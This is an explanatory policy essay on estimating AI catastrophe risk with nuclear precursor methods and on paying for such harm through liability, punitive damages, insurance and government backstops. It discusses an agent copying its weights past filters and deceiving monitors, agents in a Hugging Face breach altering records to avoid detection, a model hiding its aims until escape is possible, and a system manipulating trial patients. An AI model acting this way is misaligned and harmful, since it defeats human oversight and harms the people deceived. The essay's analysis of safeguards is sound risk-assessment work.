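In a simplified example, a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 20, and a steam-driven pump that fails 1 time in 10. The core is in danger only if all three fail, and the chance of that is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the chance is 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. Even if power returns and nobody is hurt in either case, the second power cut was 20 times as likely to endanger the core.

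An event usually counts as a precursor if its chance of leading to core damage is at least 1 in a million, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. At 1 in 10,000 it is an important precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 a significant one. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list was again at Davis-Besse, where plant staff found in 2002 that corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. Together with other faults, the corrosion had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000.

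The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 165 event reports for 2024. Analysts looked closely at 24 and found nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported. Over ten years there were 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. An injury rate would have given each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72.

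Precursors are informative even when nothing serious happens. In fiscal year 2025 no event at an American commercial nuclear power plant was serious enough to meet the criteria for the NRC's annual report on abnormal occurrences. Someone who read only that report would have learned as little about the plants as a regulator learns about AI from 15 quiet years.

The estimates are only as good as the models, however. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant. They have fully covered earthquakes only since the end of 2017, and high winds since 2020. Analysts make rough allowances for known gaps, but they can't allow for a kind of accident that nobody has thought of.

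### What an AI version would need

To do the same for AI, analysts would first need to agree on which event they are measuring the distance to. For nuclear reactors, that event is core damage, which is clearly defined. A rough equivalent for AI might be a model running on computers outside its developer's control, with nobody able to shut it down.

Learning about catastrophes that have not happened would require reports of near misses, which most reporting laws leave out, with enough detail to show which safeguards worked. The federal practices published in October 2026 ask companies to score the severity of near misses. These scores would be more useful if they were based on how close the event came to a catastrophe rather than how embarrassing it was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its analysts independent of the staff who license plants, and AI developers would need a similar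 separation between the people who score an event and those who want to release the model.

Suppose an agent in training tries to copy its own weights to an outside server. Three safeguards stand in the way: a network filter, a monitor that alerts staff, and staff who can stop the copying in time. If each fails 1 time in 20, the chance that an attempt gets through is 1 in 8,000. Now suppose someone had switched off the filter that day, but the monitor raised the alarm and staff stopped the copying. With the filter off, the attempt's chance of success was 1 in 400, which would be a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. The next auditor would know to ask who can switch off the filter and how anyone would notice.

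These numbers depend on the safeguards failing independently. A broken generator doesn't make the steam pump more likely to fail, unless something like a flood disables both. But an agent clever enough to get past the filter may also be clever enough to deceive the monitor. If 1 attempt in 100 defeats all three safeguards together, the real risk is at least 80 times the 1 in 8,000 we get by multiplying their failure rates. Nuclear engineers can estimate such shared failures from decades of records on similar equipment, which AI developers don't have. Each new model may also be better at defeating the same safeguards, so analysts would have to estimate the failure rates again for every model.

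Testers could supply some of the missing rates by trying to copy a harmless file out of the company's network a few hundred times and counting how often the filter and the monitor miss it. By the 3/n rule, if the monitor catches all 300 attempts, its failure rate is probably below 1% for attempts of that kind. Its failure rate against an opponent more skilled than the testers would still be unknown.

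### Whether AI near misses share causes with catastrophes

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a good warning because the same sequence of events led to the accident at Three Mile Island. There was a similar warning four months before the *Deepwater Horizon* exploded, when another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, nearly had the same kind of blowout after its crew relied too much on a successful pressure test. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the *Deepwater Horizon* crew. The refinery's injury rates, by contrast, measured accidents that had little to do with an exploding tower.

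AI failures differ in the same way. An agent that refunds customers twice is like a worker who slips on wet stairs. The error may be a sign that the agent's developer tests carelessly, but preventing every such error would not stop someone from using a model to help make a biological weapon.

Small failures are more informative about disasters caused by dependence on a few providers. If a faulty update from one provider disrupts thousands of companies' agents for an hour, a worse fault could disrupt them for a week in the same way. Outages like this happen often enough for insurers and auditors to study which customers had a backup and whether it worked.

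Everyday misuse of AI models gives some evidence about catastrophic misuse, but only some. People regularly trick models into ignoring their safeguards for trivial reasons, and the same tricks may work on dangerous requests. But developers often put extra safeguards on requests about weapons, so the success rate for trivial requests doesn't carry over. How much a dangerous answer would help also depends on the person's laboratory skills, which can't be learned from records of tricked chatbots.

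People disagree most about loss of control. A sceptic can point out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test and had no plans beyond it. On this view, a catastrophe would require a model that pursued its own goals for a long time while people tried to stop it, and nothing like that happened.

But a precursor analyst mainly wants to know which safeguards failed. The agents got past the containment, altered records of their activity and went unnoticed, and a model with worse aims would have to do the same. Safeguards that fail against an agent not trying to cause harm are unlikely to stop one that is. The agents' motives still matter for estimating how often such attempts would happen and how persistent they would be. The incident is therefore better evidence about the safeguards than about the chance of a catastrophe.

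The most dangerous models might produce the fewest near misses. A model with the goal of escaping would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed, if it understood that its developer would otherwise catch it. Near misses could then become rarer as the danger grew. Better training would also make them rarer, so a developer couldn't tell from the count alone which had happened. Testers can still attack the safeguards, as METR did at Anthropic, because that doesn't require a model to misbehave first.

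## Who pays when the harm exceeds what a company owns?

A company can't lose more than it owns, so a developer might do too little about the risk of an AI catastrophe even if everyone accepted analysts' estimate of how likely one is.

Suppose a company that owns $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A $100 million safeguard would halve that chance, reducing expected harm to society by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. But the company can lose no more than the $10 billion it owns, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million. The company declines the safeguard, even though the expected benefit to society is fifty times the cost.

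The company would have to own $20 billion before it had reason to buy. It would have even less reason to buy safeguards that make a disaster smaller. A shutdown system that limited the harm to $100 billion would save society $9 billion in expectation, but it would save the company nothing, because a $100 billion harm would also bankrupt it. Strict liability does not solve this, since the company in this example is already liable for all the harm.

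A trillion dollars in harm is plausible. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone, and many experts and developers warn that AI could help terrorists start an epidemic.

### What the leading developers could pay

Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden bill for $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had assets worth hundreds of billions, so they could pay. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not.

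OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Their main assets were algorithms, brands and staff, which creditors can't easily sell. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but it had lost about $5 billion the year before, and its survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money. Both companies have grown a great deal since then. But a valuation mostly reflects hopes of future profit, which might disappear after a catastrophe the company caused.

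Insurance would add little. The $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025 is 0.03% of $1 trillion. Trout also expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave several possible kinds of AI catastrophe uninsured. Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily take a dangerous product off the market, as the sale of Character.AI's platform illustrates.

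In 2024, Trout argued that developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause was the main flaw in their incentives. After looking at their finances, he changed his mind and now thinks the race for customers and founders' overconfidence matter more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. His view is reasonable for a $20 billion harm, but if the harm were $1 trillion, even a company with $500 billion would value a safeguard at only half its worth to society.

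### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that may happen before a catastrophe. A catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts, making it impossible to collect full damages afterward. If a smaller accident shows that a developer risked causing harm it could never pay for, the developer would pay for that risk as well as for the injury.

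Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some become seriously ill and sue. The developer and the drug company never wanted the system to lie to patients. A more calculating system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse, and the developer could not have been sure which kind it was releasing.

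Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's award:

punitive damages = N × (victim's loss ÷ all victims' losses) × (elasticity for this injury ÷ average elasticity)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system. The elasticity measures how closely the injury and the catastrophe share a cause. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2.

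Suppose N is $2 billion and the patients lost $20 million in total. A patient who lost $1 million, and whose injury has the average elasticity, would receive a twentieth of $2 billion, or $100 million. If the injury had half the average elasticity, the award would be $50 million.

Weil includes the elasticity because developers could otherwise cheat. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that companies might work hard to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about catastrophic risk. For instance, the developer of the trial system could train it to tell only lies that patients couldn't prove.

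The scheme also needs small accidents to be much more common than catastrophes. The $10 billion company's model carries about $10 billion in expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. If there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, the company can expect ten of them, and awards of $1 billion each would cover the $10 billion. If there are only ten small accidents per catastrophe, the company has a one-in-ten chance of having one, and the award would have to be $100 billion, ten times what the company owns.

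Punitive damages would still help a little in the second case. The company would face a 10% chance of losing its $10 billion to an award, an expected cost of $1 billion. A safeguard that halved both kinds of accident would save it about $500 million, so it would buy the $100 million safeguard after all. It would not buy one that cost $1 billion, even though society would gain $5 billion. Weil accepts that if accidents of this kind turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

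### Whether a jury could estimate the risk

Juries estimate injuries all the time, and Weil thinks they could manage that part of the formula. Estimating N is much harder. He suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each one the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that the system would do it if capable. Multiplying the two chances by the size of the harm and adding up the results would give a minimum figure for N.

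The evaluators would have to ignore that an accident had happened, because the developer didn't know about it when releasing the system. Weil admits there may be no single correct answer, and would let juries choose any answer a reasonable person could have reached.

That range could be very wide. As the 15 quiet developer-years showed, two people can agree about the whole record and still give estimates that differ sixty-fold. One expert might honestly tell a jury that N is $6 billion, and another that it is $100 million. The developer would have good reason to spend money finding an expert who gives the lower figure.

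Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes a similar objection. He expects juries' estimates to vary wildly and leave out much of what experts know, and he thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He also says that the small accidents that share a cause with a catastrophe may be hard to identify, and that such punitive damages may violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The patient in the example would receive a hundred times the compensation.

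The Hugging Face breach shows how hard the jury's job would be. It is the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but a court would have needed to know how likely OpenAI's models were to cause something far worse, and the breach is poor evidence of that.

Weil's framework now combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College notice (2026) for a talk he gave in February.

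### Compulsory catastrophe cover

Trout's compulsory insurance would apply only to the few developers of the most capable models. Each would have to buy about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, including the kinds insurers usually exclude. A developer could not buy the policy from a "captive", an insurer it owns that covers only its parent. If Google or Microsoft insured itself, no outsider would have money at stake or a reason to inspect.

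Ordinary insurers probably would not sell such policies. Trout expects, from conversations with them, that a few might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, charging 6–10% of the policy's limit each year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which returns its surplus to its members. If they refused, the government would force insurers into a joint pool, which would charge more.

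If the company in the example had $2 billion of cover, the safeguard would save the insurer 0.5% of that, or $10 million, and would still save the company $50 million. The combined $60 million is less than the safeguard's $100 million cost, so the company wouldn't buy the safeguard even if the policy were perfectly priced. The cover would have to reach $10 billion for the company and insurer together to break even.

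A mutual could do better, but only if the safeguard were research that every member could use. With five such companies, the savings would total $300 million, three times the cost. This is the strongest argument for a mutual over a pool.

The insurer could also make the safeguard a condition of cover, and a company that had to be insured would find it hard to refuse. But an insurer that would save $10 million from the safeguard has little reason to demand that a customer spend $100 million on it, especially when the customers own the insurer. A $2 billion policy therefore seems more useful for correcting overconfidence than for getting developers to adopt the safeguard. A developer that believes its risk is close to zero would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's higher estimate.

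### Whether insurers could price it

A policy limit makes pricing easier. With a $2 billion limit, the insurer needs to know how likely the harm is to exceed $2 billion, but not whether a catastrophe would cost $50 billion or $5 trillion. If the chance of exceeding the limit is 1% a year, the expected claim is $20 million a year. At 6–10% of the limit, the premium would be $120–200 million. Most of the difference between the premium and the expected claim would be a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

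Trout reviewed how insurers have priced other catastrophes and found that they do fairly well with dangers they have in mind. Life insurers model epidemics, and they weathered COVID-19. Cyber insurers paid about $3 billion for the 2017 NotPetya attack, but their claims that year still came to only 32.4% of premiums. Insurers that cover lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Some thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

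AI catastrophes are partly in the first group, because people have been describing them for years. But life insurers could study past epidemics, and cyber insurers receive claims every year. Nuclear insurers had few accidents to study, but they could inspect machinery that engineers understood. An AI insurer would have none of these advantages. It could still charge enough to stay in business without knowing which developer was the most dangerous. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell, and Trout concedes that it would be hard.

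### The Price-Anderson Act

Supporters of compulsory insurance often cite nuclear power. In the 1950s, American utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell enough of it. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, made them responsible for claims from the public, and capped their liability.

The federal government at first agreed to cover harm beyond what private insurers would pay. The industry's own payments have since taken over that role, except for small reactors, which can still receive up to $500 million in government cover according to the American Nuclear Society. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives these sums for an accident at a large reactor:

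| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, from the site's premiums | $500 million |
| Industry payments | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, in yearly instalments, and every owner stands to lose money if another owner's reactor melts down.

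This gives operators a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the institute once sent a utility's board and the government regulator warnings that the utility's managers had ignored. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, and few process audits have consequences that serious.

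The industry payments do less to make an operator careful with its own plant, because the payment for the reactor that has the accident is $158 million, the same as for each of the other 94. The owner also loses the plant, which is a much stronger incentive, and federal safety rules and insurers' inspections add to that incentive. An AI developer might not lose anything as valuable as a reactor if somebody used its model to start an epidemic.

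The AI industry is also much smaller. Raising $15 billion from five developers would require $3 billion from each. Some might be unable to pay, and an accident that damaged confidence in AI would hurt all of them just as the payments came due.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Anti-nuclear campaigners have long objected to the cap on the industry's liability. Clamshell Alliance's *Inadequate Accident Insurance* calls the insurance requirement "clearly a subsidy", arguing that nobody believes it would begin to pay for a serious accident. On this view, the public insures the industry for free against any damage above the cap.

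The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the worst accident would cost $100 billion, leaving $83.7 billion above the cap. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the free insurance is worth about $837,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is worth about $84,000. The operator avoids paying this sum, though it might be small compared with the value of the electricity in either case.

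In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout defends a cap on AI developers' liability. A company's liability is already limited to what it owns, so if the law sets the cap well above that and makes the company insure up to it, victims can collect more than they could without a cap. He also argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap, and that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would probably lead companies to cut back their activity rather than take more care.

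This is a good answer for a company worth $10 billion, but a weaker one for Alphabet, which owns more than $200 billion, because a cap could reduce the amount a company that rich stands to lose. Weil also objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He cares more about preventing the catastrophe, and a cap lets the developer ignore any damages above it.

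Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has made a modest profit for the government, but that isn't evidence that the government charged enough. An insurer of rare disasters makes money every year until the first disaster, and by the 3/n rule we can learn little about a risk this small from a record without disasters.

The early fees didn't reward safety either. Trout explains that the government charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller reactor.

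### Terrorism cover after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers hardly reacted, even though their own money was at stake. Weil hopes courts will act on warnings of this kind.

The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, then the largest insured loss in history. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues report that borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, and that this grounded airlines and stopped major construction projects.

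By one estimate, the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and destroyed property made up only $56 billion. Much of the rest came from consumers' fear, and the loss of insurance added to the damage. In 2002 Congress created a federal backstop, under which the government shares insurers' losses from a large attack, and insurers began selling cover again.

AI insurance could fail in the same way. Within months of a catastrophe, insurers could withdraw the silent coverage of AI that they never charged for. A hospital that had tested its pharmacy agent carefully would lose this coverage along with one that had tested nothing. Trout and colleagues think a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion if it set off a wider economic slowdown. They would rather have insurers openly exclude AI catastrophes now, so companies know they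 are exposed, and then build coverage that could survive one.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers could also borrow from investors by selling catastrophe bonds. The insurer pays a high rate of interest, and if a defined disaster happens, it keeps some or all of the investors' money to pay claims. The money is held in a trust from the start, so the insurer doesn't depend on investors being able to pay later.

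Some economists hope that the price of such bonds would show how dangerous investors think AI is. If investors demanded 8% above the normal interest rate on one developer's bond and 3% on another's, the gap would suggest that they thought the first developer's AI was more dangerous. But developers know far more than investors about their own models, and investors charge extra for what they don't know. A developer might pay the extra 8% because its model was dangerous or merely because the company was secretive, so someone would still have to examine the model. Catastrophe bonds also supply only about 0.5% of cover even in the cyber market.

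Private insurers' money is also limited. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. A single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of it, leaving little for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

### The government as last insurer

Only governments could pay for most of a loss that large, and voters would probably demand it. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so it already insures AI developers for free. This creates moral hazard, but how much depends on whom the government helps.

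If the government compensates only the victims, the $10 billion company still loses everything, and the safeguard is still worth $50 million to it. If the government rescues the company because banks and hospitals depend on its models, the company keeps its $10 billion and the safeguard is worth nothing to it. Either promise could also make insurers and customers less careful, since they would expect the government to pay. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism backstop created moral hazard, and describe the backstop as a straight subsidy.

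Tran questions whether taxpayers should cover harm that private AI companies can't pay for. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines partly because vaccination protects everyone, and it is less obvious that a new chatbot does. Trout and colleagues answer that a government that commits in advance to cover such harm can set conditions in return, such as security requirements, disclosure and fees. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of models, which they have no other way to get.

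A fee would change the company's decision if its size depended on whether the company bought the safeguard. The expected harm beyond what the company could pay is about $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it. A fee equal to that harm would take everything the company owns if it didn't buy the safeguard, and about half if it did. Even a fee of a tenth of that harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million if the company bought the safeguard, which costs $100 million, so the company would buy it.

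Someone still has to come up with the 1% figure. Trout proposes regular surveys of experts, most of them independent of the industry. The surveys would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to. Developers would answer too, but the government could leave out a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

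The method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if most experts share a mistaken belief, the survey will pay them for reporting it. Trout also says the method needs more testing. For human extinction, he points out that a government could no more pay than a company could, so the fee would be a tax on the risk and not insurance. There would be no claims from which to learn that the experts had set the fee too low.
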